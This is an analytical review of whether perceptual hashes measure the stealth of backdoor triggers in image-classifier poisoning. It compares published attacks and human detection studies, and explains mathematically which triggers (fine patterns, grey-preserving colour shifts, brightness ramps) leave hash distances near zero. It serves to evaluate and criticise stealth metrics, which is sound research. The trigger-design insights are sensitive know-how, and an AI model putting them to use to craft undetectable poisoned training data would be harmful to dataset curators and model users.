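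Xu and colleagues conclude that SAB did better than the other two attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 its distances cluster around a median close to 0, while on Fashion-MNIST they are larger and have a wider spread, which an average would have hidden. However, the paper does not give the hash length or name the program used, so a reader cannot convert the distances into percentages. The other two attacks are also a lenient standard, because both leave patches that Xu and colleagues consider easy to see.

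### Re-saved copies and unrelated pictures

A distance needs two reference points, one for pictures that should count as the same and one for pictures that should not.

For the lower reference point, the researcher re-saves each clean image without a trigger, in the same way as the poisoned one, and hashes the copy. This shows how much saving alone changes the hash. It matters most for photographs from the web, which are usually JPEGs already, so editing one and saving it as a JPEG compresses it a second time. If the poisoned images differ from their originals by 0.5 bits on average and the re-saved copies by 0.4, saving accounts for most of the distance.

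Liao and colleagues did not report such a baseline, but McKeown and Buchanan's compression test on Flickr photographs is a rough substitute. Compression changed the pHash by about a third of a bit on average, almost exactly as much as the fixed trigger changed it in the traffic signs. The photographs were much larger than the signs, so the match may be a coincidence. But the test used a JPEG quality of 30, which is low enough to leave visible blocks in many pictures, so a similarity of 99.5 per cent does not by itself show that people would see no difference.

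For the upper reference point, the researcher compares the hashes of different clean images from the same data set, which may be less than 32 bits apart because the images share a layout. Even a small sample gives a detailed distribution, since 500 images form 124,750 pairs. Comparing images within each class is also useful, because two different stop signs probably have closer hashes than a stop sign and a speed limit sign. If one in a hundred pairs of different stop signs lies within 10 bits, a poisoned stop sign 10 bits from its original is no closer to it than some different stop signs are to each other.

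The two reference points show whether a poisoned image's distance from its original is closer to that of a harmless copy or to that of another picture, but not at what distance people begin to notice a change.

### The reasons for using a hash

Liao and colleagues present the hash as a test of machine detection, whereas Xu and colleagues say it is close to how people judge images by eye.

Supporting the first reason would require running a detector and showing that poisoned images with small hash distances get past it, which Liao and colleagues did not do. They tested two defences, adding random noise to incoming images and blurring them, but these try to destroy the trigger and don't detect anything. Noise had little effect on either pattern, while blurring cut the success rate of the adaptive pattern by 34.6 per cent and left that of the fixed one almost unchanged. They also discuss looking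 for an excess of one label or for clusters in the network's internal features, and describe the clustering idea as speculative.

In one scenario, Liao and colleagues assume the attacker knows the training data. They copy pictures from it, add the trigger and a wrong label to the copies, and put them back alongside the originals. Here, a close hash could even help a defender. Searching the set for near-duplicates, which is what perceptual hashes are for, would find pairs of pictures with the same hash and different labels. A trigger that changed the hash more would be harder to find this way.

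For their second measure, Liao and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which, like the DCT, splits a picture into coarse and fine wave patterns. They discarded the coarse ones and measured what was left. The average was 2.24 × 10⁷ for the originals, 2.25 × 10⁷ with the fixed pattern and 2.23 × 10⁷ with the adaptive one. They take these close values as further evidence that the content is intact. But the added patterns on their own measured only about 2.6 × 10⁴, roughly a thousandth as much as the pictures, so neither could have changed the total much. This measure does not test detection either, because a detector that looked for a trigger's particular frequencies might still find it.

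The two measures also rank the patterns differently. The fixed pattern has the higher hash similarity, but when Liao and colleagues examined the patterns alone, the standard deviation of its high-frequency values was about eight times the adaptive pattern's. They infer that the fixed pattern changes certain frequencies more drastically and call it the less ideal of the two.

Xu and colleagues assert that a stranger would find it hard to pick out the poisoned images, but they did not test this with people. Doing so would take a study like the one by Liu and colleagues, which collected more than 1,500 questionnaire responses. Xu and colleagues also found larger hash distances on Fashion-MNIST, which they attribute to the plain black backgrounds, but they say that people would still struggle to see much difference in those images. If so, the hash detected a change that people would miss, and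 it was a poor guide to human vision on that data set.

Wang and colleagues first describe pHash as a measure of overall features rather than abrupt pixel changes, but then list it with mean squared error as a measure of "pixel-wise similarity" and use SSIM for human perception. Across these papers, researchers use the same 64-bit hash as a proxy for machine detection, human perception and pixel error without testing whether it tracks any of them.

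### How often papers report a hash

Most recent backdoor papers that measure visual stealth don't use a perceptual hash. *3S-Attack* (2025) uses PSNR and SSIM. *DSBA* (2026) uses those two plus LPIPS, FSIM (which compares image features such as edges) and FID (which compares sets of images instead of pairs). *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) describes LPIPS, PSNR and SSIM as the three standard measures of perceptual quality. Even *Clean Image May be Dangerous*, which attacks a search system that finds similar pictures by comparing learned hashes, evaluates its poisoned images with PSNR and SSIM.

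Perceptual hashes are clearly a less common choice than PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, although nobody appears to have counted systematically and a handful of papers is too few to estimate a percentage. Two broad comparisons do include them, since both collect many measures to see whether they agree. Tajalli and colleagues' comparison of ten attacks, from October 2026, uses pHash as one of ten measures of change in the image, and Liu and colleagues' set of 24 measures from 2022 also included perceptual hashes. Papers that propose a new attack, such as those by Liao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, seem to use a hash much less often.

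One practical reason may be that an attacker can build those three measures into the trigger's design. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, penalise their trigger generator during training whenever the PSNR of a poisoned image falls below 30 decibels. This works because PSNR changes smoothly with the pixels, so the training procedure can calculate which small adjustments would raise it. A hash distance stays constant until a bit flips and then jumps, so the same calculation gives no useful direction for adjustment.

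For the same reason, a hash can be a more independent check than a metric used in training. Once Lin and colleagues have trained a trigger to reach 30 decibels, a PSNR of about 30 mostly confirms that the training worked. Xu and colleagues included LPIPS in the training of SAB, so a good LPIPS score would have been weak evidence. They did not train SAB to keep the pHash close, and its poor pHash result on Fashion-MNIST shows that it could fail this check.

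PSNR is also easier to interpret because it has a familiar range of values. Lin and colleagues note that most invisible attacks fall between 26 and 34 decibels, so readers can compare a new result with earlier ones, although the range only describes attacks that researchers have called invisible. Backdoor research has no comparable range for hash distances, and one would be hard to assemble from published results because studies use different hash lengths and programs, and differ on whether a higher score means more or less similar.

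## Which alterations change the hash and which do not

All four hashes reduce an image to a few dozen comparisons between coarse brightness values. An alteration can change the bits only by moving those values relative to one another, so we can predict which triggers will change a hash. Adding the same grey value to every pixel should have no effect, nor should changing colours without changing the grey levels. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel should have almost no effect. A small, strong mark should affect pHash much more than aHash.

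These predictions can be checked against the experiments of Liu and colleagues, who applied 23 versions of their 20 attacks to images from six data sets and averaged the hash distances for each version. Some of the attacks are backdoors, and the rest are evasion attacks, which alter an image to fool an already trained model. One data set has photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, and the other five have small images such as traffic signs and digits.

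### The hash length behind the averages

Liu and colleagues do not state the length of their hashes, so converting their distances to percentages requires an assumption. The most likely length is 64 bits, the default in ImageHash. Tessl's *hash generation*, a guide to that library, shows a default hash size of 8 for pHash, which means an 8 by 8 block of coefficients.

For their attack, Liao and colleagues designed a fixed pattern that changed their own 64-bit pHash by 0.32 bits on average. Liu and colleagues measured 0.36 bits for their version of the pattern. A 256-bit hash would probably have changed more, because it also records finer waves, which are weaker in most photographs and therefore closer to the threshold at which a bit flips.

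All but one of the pHash averages that Liu and colleagues give to three decimal places end in 0, 3 or 7, as multiples of 1/300 do. Several of the aHash averages are odd multiples of 1/600. Both patterns fit averages over 600 images if every pHash distance is even, as it should be with the median threshold that ImageHash uses. They also suggest that the hash averages come from about 100 images per data set, although the paper describes 1,000. Even with 100 images per data set, the margin of error for the fixed pattern would be only about 0.06 bits if each changed hash differed by 2 bits.

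The table gives the average distances in bits for nine of the attacks. The last column assumes 64 bits.

| Alteration | PSNR (dB) | aHash | dHash | pHash | wHash | pHash similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine periodic pattern | 34.3 | 0.36 | 1.22 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 99.4% |
| Brightness ramp | 25.6 | 0.61 | 3.47 | 1.51 | 4.47 | 97.6% |
| Adaptive noise pattern | 34.6 | 0.55 | 2.78 | 1.62 | 1.49 | 97.5% |
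| Warping | 33.6 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 2.66 | 1.73 | 95.8% |
| Translucent cartoon overlay | 19.8 | 2.00 | 5.16 | 3.90 | 3.36 | 93.9% |
| Shift in hue and saturation | 16.5 | 5.17 | 6.35 | 6.38 | 5.55 | 90.0% |
| Square of 4 by 4 pixels | 25.2 | 1.67 | 2.45 | 7.75 | 1.69 | 87.9% |
| Instagram-style filter | 12.6 | 11.71 | 11.83 | 11.21 | 13.36 | 82.5% |
| Larger square | 19.0 | 6.29 | 4.37 | 12.95 | 6.26 | 79.8% |

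### Why a fine pattern barely changes the hash

The fixed pattern raises one pixel in every 2 by 2 block by 10 levels. If i is the row and j the column, both counted from zero, the change at each pixel is

v(i, j) = 2.5 + 2.5 · (−1)^i + 2.5 · (−1)^j + 2.5 · (−1)^(i + j).

This is 10 where i and j are both even and 0 everywhere else. The first term brightens the whole picture by 2.5 levels. The other three alternate between +2.5 and −2.5, one from row to row, one from column to column, and one in a chequerboard.

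On a 32 by 32 traffic sign, each aHash cell covers 16 pixels, four of which rise by 10 levels. Every cell's average therefore rises by exactly 2.5 levels, and so does the overall mean. The difference between each cell and the mean stays the same, so no aHash bit should flip. The same holds for wHash, which compares the same kind of block averages with their median.

For pHash, the even brightening goes into the constant coefficient, which lies above the median anyway. The alternating terms do leave a small trace in the low frequencies, because a row of 32 alternating cells does not match any single cosine wave. Transforming the row +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on gives

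X[n] = 0.25 / cos(nπ / 64) for odd n, and 0 for even n.

The coefficient is 0.25 at n = 1, 0.27 at n = 7 and 5.1 at n = 31. The energy at each n is the square of its coefficient, and the lowest eight coefficients hold less than 1 per cent of the row's energy.

In the full 8 by 8 block, the pattern raises the constant coefficient by 160, changes eight others by about 5 and sixteen by less than 0.2, and does not change the other 39. A smooth wave across the picture with a height of only 0.16 grey levels would also change a coefficient by 5. A bit can therefore flip only if its coefficient was already very close to the median. Apart from the even brightening, more than 99 per cent of the pattern's squared error is in coefficients that pHash discards.

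The measured distances are consistent with this. The pattern's average pHash distance, 0.36 bits, is the lowest of the 23 versions, and its aHash and wHash distances are also below half a bit. Rounding and clipping probably cause much of the remaining distance. A program that rounds each cell to a whole number can turn a rise of 2.5 into 2 in one cell and 3 in another, and a pixel near 255 cannot rise by the full 10. The dHash distance is larger, perhaps because 32 pixels do not divide evenly into nine cells, so some cells contain more altered pixels than others. In a plain area, where neighbouring cells are almost equal, a difference of less than one level can reverse a comparison.

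The frequency of the change matters as well as its size. The Carlini–Wagner attack, an evasion attack that searches for the smallest change that will fool a model, has the highest PSNR in the comparison, 44.3 decibels, but it changes the pHash by 0.61 bits, more than the fixed pattern does. Smoothfool, another evasion attack, filters its changes so that they vary gradually across the picture. Its average PSNR is 34.4 decibels, almost the same as the fixed pattern's, but its pHash distance is 3.78 bits, about ten times as large.

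That comparison slightly exaggerates the role of frequency, because Smoothfool's mean squared error is 65 and the fixed pattern's is 24. The two can have a similar average PSNR because a few images with very large changes raise the mean error much more than they lower the mean PSNR. But FGSM, an older evasion attack whose changes look like noise, has a mean squared error of 59 and changed the pHash by only 1.81 bits.

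Random noise falls between the fine pattern and the smooth changes in its effect on the hash, because it spreads evenly over all frequencies. Noise with the same squared error as the fixed pattern changes each of the 64 coefficients by about 5, while the pattern changes only eight of them by that much. Liao and colleagues' adaptive pattern is more like noise in this respect. Their version, which changed no pixel by more than 6 levels, had a hash similarity of 99.1 per cent. Liu and colleagues' version had a similarity of 97.5 per cent, but it must be stronger, because its mean squared error of 48 means a typical pixel changed by about 6.9 levels. The two studies used different images, but the stronger pattern probably accounts for much of the drop.

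A fine repeating pattern, even a fairly strong one, is therefore almost certain to leave the pHash similarity above 99 per cent. Raising the affected pixels by 30 levels would lower the PSNR to 24.6 decibels, but it would change the eight affected coefficients only as much as a smooth wave less than half a level high would.

### A small patch

One of the attacks puts a black-and-white square of 4 by 4 pixels in a corner. On a 32 by 32 image, the square fills exactly one of the 64 aHash cells. Suppose for simplicity that it raises all 16 pixels by 100 levels. The cell then rises by 100 and the mean by 100/64, or about 1.6. This may flip the bit for that cell and for any other cell that was less than 1.6 levels above the mean. The measured average of 1.67 flipped bits is about what one would expect.

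With pHash, the same square affects every bit's coefficient, because each wave runs across the whole picture and therefore through the corner. The formula from the fine pattern gives these changes for a square in the top left corner:

| Half-cycles across and down | Change in the coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 95 |
| 4 and 4 | 41 |
| 7 and 7 | 2 |

The average over the block is about 43. In another corner the sizes are the same, but some signs reverse. The measured pHash distance is 7.75 bits, more than four times the aHash distance. Another attack in the comparison also uses a 4 by 4 square, and its average distances are similar, at 1.84 bits for aHash and 7.99 for pHash.

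When these distances are converted to similarities, how close an image appears to the original depends heavily on the hash. The image with the first square scores 97.4 per cent by aHash and 87.9 per cent by pHash. A paper that reported only aHash could present an image with a plainly visible black-and-white square as a near match.

The choice of hash can also reverse which of two attacks appears to change the images more. The square changed the images almost three times as much as warping did when measured by pHash, but slightly less than warping when measured by dHash and wHash.

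These distances depend on the patch and the image. A larger square, covering 5.7 per cent of the pixels on average, changed the pHash by 12.95 bits, more than any other attack in the comparison. Tajalli and colleagues' patch changed the hash by only about 1.7 bits on CIFAR-10, assuming a 64-bit hash. On a 224 by 224 photograph, a 4 by 4 square covers about one pixel in 3,000. After the program shrinks the photograph to 32 by 32, the square's effect on each coefficient is about 49 times weaker than on an image that starts at that size, so even pHash may not change.

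### Changes of colour

Because the hashes start from a greyscale image, a strong colour change can leave them almost untouched. Suppose someone lowers the green by 10 levels and raises the blue by 51 throughout a picture. With the usual weights of 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue, the grey level changes by −5.87 + 5.81 = −0.06, most of which disappears in rounding. The PSNR over the three colour channels is 18.6 decibels, worse than for most of the attacks Liu and colleagues tested, and the blue tint would be obvious beside the original. The hashes would barely change, except where the blue was already too close to 255 to rise by 51 or the green too close to 0 to fall by 10.

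*Phase Shift-Based Covert Backdoor Attack Strategy in Deep Neural Networks* describes a trigger that splits each image into one brightness channel and two colour channels and alters only the colour. The brightness channel is usually the same weighted sum that the hashes use to convert an image to greyscale. A hash distance near zero would therefore result from that conversion and would not show whether the colours had visibly changed. The paper reports no hash distances, but it gives an SSIM of 0.975 and an LPIPS of 0.011 on traffic signs, and its method discards any poisoned image whose LPIPS is too high.

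*Color Backdoor*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, also uses a colour trigger, shifting the colour of every pixel by the same amount. Applying this shift to the red, green and blue values changes every grey level by the same amount, so the shift cancels out in the hashes even if it makes the picture much brighter. The main results use LUV, a colour system that separates lightness from colour. An even shift in LUV is not quite even after conversion back to red, green and blue, so it could flip some bits. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a large shift makes the picture less realistic, and they limit it with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. PSNR computed on the colour image would register a tint that all four hashes missed.

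Many changes that people would call colour changes also alter the grey levels. An attack in Liu and colleagues' study that shifts hue and saturation at random changed the pHash by 6.38 bits. The attack uses the HSV colour system, in which "value" means the largest of the red, green and blue levels. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 255, but their grey levels are about 226 and 29. Shifting the hue of a yellow sign to blue therefore makes it much darker in greyscale, while the grey parts of the picture stay the same.

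Colour changes need a separate measure. According to PyPI, ImageHash also has a colour hash, which records the distribution of colours in an image but not their positions. It could register an overall tint, but might miss a trigger that rearranged colours without changing their proportions.

### Brightness, contrast and filters

An edit that multiplies every grey level by the same positive number and then adds a constant, as even brightening does, leaves the hash unchanged as long as rounding and clipping do not interfere. The block averages and their thresholds change in the same way, so the margin between them may grow or shrink but keeps its sign. In pHash, the edit multiplies every coefficient except the constant one by the same number, which preserves their order. A picture can therefore lose half its contrast and keep the same hash.

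This helps to explain the low distance for the cartoon overlay, a Hello Kitty picture blended into the whole image. Blending lowers the original's contrast by a constant factor and adds a faint copy of the cartoon, and only the cartoon can flip bits. The overlay changed pixels by an average of 24.5 levels, compared with 2.0 for the 4 by 4 square, which left most pixels unchanged. But the overlay's pHash distance was only half the square's.

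A gradual change in brightness can have an even smaller effect on pHash. One of the backdoors adds a brightness ramp that increases steadily from one side of the picture to the other. The average change of 11.8 levels and the mean squared error of 182 fit a ramp that rises from 0 to about 24. About three quarters of the ramp's squared error is uniform brightening, which raises only the constant coefficient. Most of the rest falls into the coefficient for a single half-cycle across the picture, which changes by about 320, while no other coefficient changes by more than about 36. A change in one coefficient, however large, can flip only that coefficient's own bit and, by shifting the median, usually one more. The pHash distance was 1.51 bits, slightly less than for the adaptive noise pattern, although the ramp's squared error was almost four times as large.

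Photo filters often use a curve that brightens dark areas more than light ones. This can change aHash without changing the order of the cells. For example, three cells with grey levels of 20, 100 and 200 have a mean of 106.7, so the middle one gets a 0. A square-root curve, scaled to keep 255 as the maximum, turns them into 71, 160 and 226. The mean becomes 152.3, and the middle cell gets a 1. wHash and dHash would not change, because the median is still the middle cell and every neighbour comparison gives the same result.

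Nashville, the Instagram-style filter that Liu and colleagues tested, changed all four hashes by 11 to 13 bits. Its wHash distance was the largest of the four, so a brightness curve alone cannot be the main reason. The filter must have changed which parts of the picture were brighter than others, perhaps because it treats the colour channels differently or pushes bright areas to white. Its pHash similarity of 82.5 per cent shows that the picture changed a lot, but not that it looks edited, because ordinary photographs often have filters too.

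### Warping

Warping moves parts of a picture by small distances, which bends its outlines slightly. Its effect on pHash depends on the size of those distances relative to the picture. If everything in an image 32 pixels wide moves one pixel to the right, the finest wave in the pHash block, which has seven half-cycles, shifts by 7 × 180 / 32, or about 39 degrees. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the same move shifts it by less than 6 degrees. A real warp pushes different areas in different directions, so some of these effects cancel.

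Liu and colleagues measured a pHash distance of 2.66 bits for warping, about seven times the distance for the fine pattern, even though the two have almost the same PSNR. Warping moves edges, which changes the coarse layout of light and dark that pHash records, while the fine pattern barely affects that layout. But a viewer may not care whether the edge of a sign is half a pixel further to the left, particularly without the original for comparison. The larger pHash distance is therefore not a good reason to call the warp less stealthy than the pattern.

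### Plain backgrounds

Xu and colleagues found larger pHash distances for SAB on Fashion-MNIST, which has solid black backgrounds, than on CIFAR-10. This may be because many values in the clean clothing pictures are close to their thresholds.

A black background does not have this effect on every hash. In aHash, black cells lie far below the mean if the garment is bright, so their margins are large. In dHash, neighbouring black cells are equal, so raising the right-hand one by a single level can flip the bit. In wHash, if the background fills more than half the cells, the median is also black, and a slight change to any of those cells can put it above the threshold.

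The brightness ramp changed wHash by 4.47 bits but aHash by only 0.61, probably because wHash compares block averages with their median and aHash compares them with their mean. Half of Liu and colleagues' data sets show digits. When a plain background fills most of a digit image, the median lies among the background's grey levels, with many cells close to it, while the mean lies between the background and the digit. A gentle ramp can then change which background cells are above the median without moving many of them past the mean.

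Xu and colleagues used pHash, where the shape of the bright area matters. Take a row of eight cells with grey levels 0, 0, 200, 200, 200, 200, 0, 0, like a slice through a shirt on a black background. The DCT coefficients are

400, 0, −261, 0, 0, 0, 108, 0.

Five of the eight values are zero, and so is the median, which gives the hash 10000010. Raising the first cell by one level turns the five zeros into positive numbers between 0.10 and 0.49 and moves the median to 0.38, so the hash becomes 11010010. A change that nobody could see has flipped two of the eight bits. By contrast, in the uneven row of four cells used earlier to compare the hashes, the pHash stayed the same when one cell darkened by 14 levels.

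The margins here are small because the shape is simple and symmetrical. A uniform grey background would give the same zeros. Shirts and trousers are usually centred and close to symmetrical, so many of their coefficients probably lie near the median. A shoe seen from the side should have fewer such coefficients. Small margins could therefore plausibly explain the larger distances on Fashion-MNIST, but the black background is only part of the reason.

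Another possible reason is that the SAB trigger is stronger on clothes than on CIFAR-10 photographs, since a neural network generates it separately for each picture. Xu and colleagues do not report a pixel error that would rule this out. Adding the same faint noise to both sets of clean images and comparing the hash distances would show how much the pictures themselves contribute.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the data set was not a significant factor in their numerical scores, but they rescaled the scores before comparing them, which may have hidden differences in overall level. They also used no data set of objects on solid black. Even their version of the MNIST digits has patches of colour photographs in the background.

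A larger hash distance on a plain background may also reflect a change that people can see. Liu and colleagues' participants flagged most of the attacks at a high rate on synthetic digits with clean backgrounds, which have little texture to hide noise. People might also notice SAB on clothes, although Xu and colleagues judge the change hard to see.

### The error to expect from each alteration

These are side effects of how the hashes work, but people can also manipulate hashes deliberately. A small distance is therefore weaker evidence if the trigger's designer knew which hash the evaluator would use. In the table, "false reassurance" means a small distance despite a visible change, and "false alarm" means a large distance despite a change that people would overlook or accept as natural.

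| Alteration | aHash and wHash | dHash | pHash | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even change in brightness or contrast | Almost nothing without clipping | Almost nothing without clipping | Almost nothing without clipping | False reassurance if the change is strong |
| Fine repeating pattern | Almost nothing | Slight changes in plain areas | Almost nothing | False reassurance |
| Colour change with the same grey level | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | False reassurance |
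| Gradual shading | Few aHash bits, sometimes many wHash bits | A few bits | Usually one or two coefficients | False reassurance, especially from pHash |
| Small high-contrast patch on a small image | Mainly the cell under the patch | A few comparisons near the patch | All the coefficients, so often many bits | False reassurance from every hash except pHash |
| Slight warping | A few bits near edges | A few bits near edges | A few bits, more on small images | False alarm if the shapes still look natural |
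| Photo filter | Many bits | Many bits | Many bits | False alarm if the viewer has no original |
| Faint noise on a plain or symmetrical picture | Few aHash bits, sometimes many wHash bits | Many bits in flat areas | More bits than on a varied picture | False alarm if the noise is too faint to see |

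## Whether hash distance predicts what people notice

A small hash distance is falsely reassuring only if people would notice the change. Liu and colleagues tested whether people would notice, using the same 23 attack versions and six data sets for which they had computed hash distances, so the two sets of results can be compared directly.

### The inspection experiment

The participants were senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions. Over six weeks they returned 1,526 questionnaires containing 30,369 judgements. Liu and colleagues chose these students because they are more like the people who manage real data sets and models than the general public is.

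Each questionnaire had 20 items and followed one of three formats. Some students saw pairs of images, a clean one followed by the same image after a randomly chosen attack, and said whether the two looked identical. One pair in ten was identical. Others first saw three clean images from a data set, then judged 20 different images from that data set one at a time as benign or suspicious. The rest did the same task without the three examples.

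The detection rate is the share of judgements that marked an altered image as different or suspicious. The table also shows how often students flagged unaltered images.

| What the student could compare with | Questionnaires | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, side by side | 504 | 75.9% | 5.2% | 70.7 |
| Three other clean images | 512 | 62.2% | 12.5% | 49.7 |
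| Nothing | 510 | 67.9% | 23.7% | 44.2 |

Most of the attacks were easy to see beside the original. Students noticed 17 of the 23 more than 70 per cent of the time, and 11 of them more than 85 per cent.

Students with no reference detected a larger share of the altered images than students with three clean examples. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against the common claim that altered images easily get past people who don't know the data set. But students with no reference also flagged almost twice as many clean images. The difference between their rates of flagging altered and clean images was smaller, so they were slightly worse at telling the two apart.

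Most of the false alarms came from images that look odd even when clean. On MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits on patches of colour photographs, students with no reference flagged 48.8 per cent of the clean images. With three examples, the rate fell to 30.3 per cent. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs of everyday objects and animals, the false alarm rate stayed below 5.5 per cent in all three situations.

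### Comparing two rankings

To find out whether the hashes predict these detection rates, Liu and colleagues used rank correlation. They ranked the attacks by average hash distance and by detection rate, then measured how well the two rankings agree. *CLPIPS* (2026), a paper on measuring the similarity of AI-generated images, gives the formula for the most common version, Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

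where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite ones give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

Liu and colleagues state exact side-by-side detection rates for five attacks, which are enough for an example:

| Alteration | pHash distance (bits) | Rank | Noticed side by side | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner noise | 0.61 | 1 | 23.3% | 1 |
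| Warping | 2.66 | 2 | 28.5% | 2 |
| Watermark | 10.93 | 3 | 98.7% | 4 |
| Instagram-style filter | 11.21 | 4 | 98.6% | 3 |
| Larger square | 12.95 | 5 | 98.9% | 5 |

Only the watermark and the filter have different ranks on the two sides, each by one place. The sum of d² is 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The two detection rates behind that disagreement differ by a tenth of a percentage point, which is far too little to matter, but a rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps. (Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues call warping the least noticed attack in this condition, so the first two rates may be the wrong way round. That would lower ρ to 0.8.)

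These five attacks are mostly extreme cases, so they make the hash look better than it is. The next table gives the correlations for all 23 attacks. PSNR and SSIM rise with similarity, so their correlations are negative, but the table leaves out the minus signs.

| Measure | Original beside the image | Other clean images | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| aHash | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
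| wHash | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| dHash | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

pHash is the best of the four hashes in every column. Side by side, it does almost as well as the measures that researchers normally use. Without the original, all the measures get worse, and LPIPS has a clearer lead.

Liu and colleagues also report Kendall's correlation, which is easier to interpret because it counts pairs of attacks. Kendall's values for pHash are 0.58 side by side, 0.40 with other clean images and 0.34 with no reference. This means that the attack with the larger pHash distance is also the one people notice more often in about 79, 70 and 67 per cent of pairs, respectively. Guessing would be right for 50 per cent of pairs, and LPIPS is right for about 82, 75 and 73 per cent.

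With only 23 attacks, these correlations are imprecise. A rough 95 per cent interval for the pHash value of 0.75 runs from 0.48 to 0.89, so the study cannot establish that PSNR is better than pHash for side-by-side inspection. Some of the attacks are also similar to one another. Six are FGSM or close relatives of it, with similar pixel errors, and two use nearly the same 4 by 4 square. In the condition with no reference, a correlation has to exceed about 0.41 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and pHash is the only one of the four hashes whose correlation does.

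### Averages, not single images

Each attack contributes one average hash distance and one detection rate to the correlation. The correlation doesn't directly measure whether, among images with the same trigger, people more often notice the ones whose hashes changed most. That relationship could easily be weaker, because trivial alterations change some pictures' hashes a lot, and averaging over hundreds of images hides this. A curator therefore can't conclude from a correlation of 0.75 that a photograph 6 bits from its original is more conspicuous than another at 2 bits.

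Much of the overall correlation probably comes from the difference between patch attacks and noise attacks. The five attacks that paste a patch onto the image had pHash distances of roughly 8 to 13 bits, and students noticed them 92.7 per cent of the time in side-by-side comparisons. The noise attacks had much smaller distances and lower detection rates.

Among the noise attacks alone, pHash does much worse. With no reference, its correlation with the detection rate was 0.41, compared with 0.75 for both PSNR and LPIPS. This group has 12 attacks, so a correlation below about 0.59 could be chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that some image measures can replace a user study when the trigger is noise spread over the whole picture. Their figures support this for PSNR and LPIPS but not for the hashes. This is a serious weakness because the triggers that authors claim are invisible are often faint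 noise.

### Attacks that break the ordering

The fine periodic pattern had the smallest pHash distance of all 23 attacks, but students noticed warping and the Carlini–Wagner attack less often. Those two had clearly lower detection rates than all the others, so the rate for the fine pattern must have been above 28.5 per cent.

The group averages allow a rough upper estimate of how often students noticed the fine pattern. It belongs to a group of six attacks that transform the whole image, which students noticed 72.9 per cent of the time on average. They noticed warping 28.5 per cent of the time and the Instagram-style filter 98.6 per cent of the time, so the average for the other four attacks (the fine pattern, the brightness ramp, the cartoon overlay and the shift in hue and saturation) is 77.6 per cent. If students noticed each of the last three at least 85 per cent of the time, which is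 plausible for changes of that size, they noticed the fine pattern at most about 55 per cent of the time.

Between three and six in ten students probably saw a difference that left most of the hashes unchanged. If students noticed the fine pattern less often than the filter, then adding it to the example of five attacks ranks it lowest by hash distance but third lowest by detection rate, which lowers ρ from 0.90 to 0.77.

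Warping changed the pHash more than the adaptive noise pattern or FGSM did, but only 28.5 per cent of judgements marked the warped image as different. That figure averaged 62.0 per cent for the noise-based evasion attacks and was between 70 and 80 per cent for the noise-based backdoors. People seem to notice a slightly bent outline less often than grain on a smooth surface, even when they can look back at the original.

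These cases matter because many users of perceptual hashes apply a fixed cut-off. *Abstract Images Have Different Levels of Retrievability Per Reverse Image Search Engine* (2022) describes perceptual hashes as a stand-in for human judgements of similarity, and treats two pictures as probably the same if their pHashes differ by no more than 5 bits. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, only seven attacks had an average pHash distance above 5 bits, assuming the usual 64-bit hash. Students noticed 17 attacks more than 70 per cent of the time, so at least ten of these had average distances within the cut-off. The rule is therefore far too loose for testing whether changes are invisible, though it may work well for finding copies.

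Two pictures that look clearly different can also be a short hash distance apart. *MONET* (2026) describes a large image collection built with pHash as the first duplicate filter, which removed more than 21 million images. One cluster of supposed duplicates consisted of centred objects on white backgrounds. The paper concludes that pHash treats similar overall colour distribution and coarse layout as "perceptual identity", and adds a second pass with a trained network. This observation comes from data cleaning, not an experiment with viewers, but it is consistent with what the hash is designed to record.

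### When the viewer has no original

The Instagram-style filter and the larger square have similar pHash distances, and side by side, students noticed both almost every time. Without the original, their detection rates were completely different:

| Alteration | pHash distance (bits) | Original beside the image | Other clean images | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram-style filter | 11.21 | 98.6% | 33–39% | 33–39% |
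| Larger square | 12.95 | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Warping | 2.66 | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| None (clean images) | 0 | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |

Without the original images for comparison, students flagged the filtered images only about 9 to 15 percentage points more often than untouched ones. But a square pasted over a traffic sign looks wrong even to viewers who have not seen the original.

Warping raised the share of images flagged by 23 points side by side, but by only 9 points with no reference. The share of warped images flagged was higher with no reference (32.6 per cent) than side by side (28.5 per cent), but students with no reference also flagged 23.7 per cent of clean images.

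This also explains why the correlations fall when students can't see the original. A hash distance measures how much an image differs from its original, and students judged something similar when they saw the two side by side. In the other two conditions, they had to decide whether an image looked natural, without comparing it to the original. The overall detection rate for attacks that transform the whole image fell from 72.9 per cent side by side to about 50 per cent in the other conditions. The rate for patches fell only from 92.7 to 89.0 per cent when students had clean examples instead of the original.

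Careless answers probably don't explain the weaker correlations. The detection rates with other clean images and with no reference came from separate sets of questionnaires, and their rank correlation was 0.97. The students agreed closely about which attacks looked suspicious, but ranking the attacks by hash distance gave a different order.

Most curators never see the original images, so the correlation between hash distance and what people notice that best matches their situation is 0.53 if they know the collection and 0.47 if they do not. This is a problem for anyone who uses a hash to support a claim about poisoned training data.

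### How far students resemble curators

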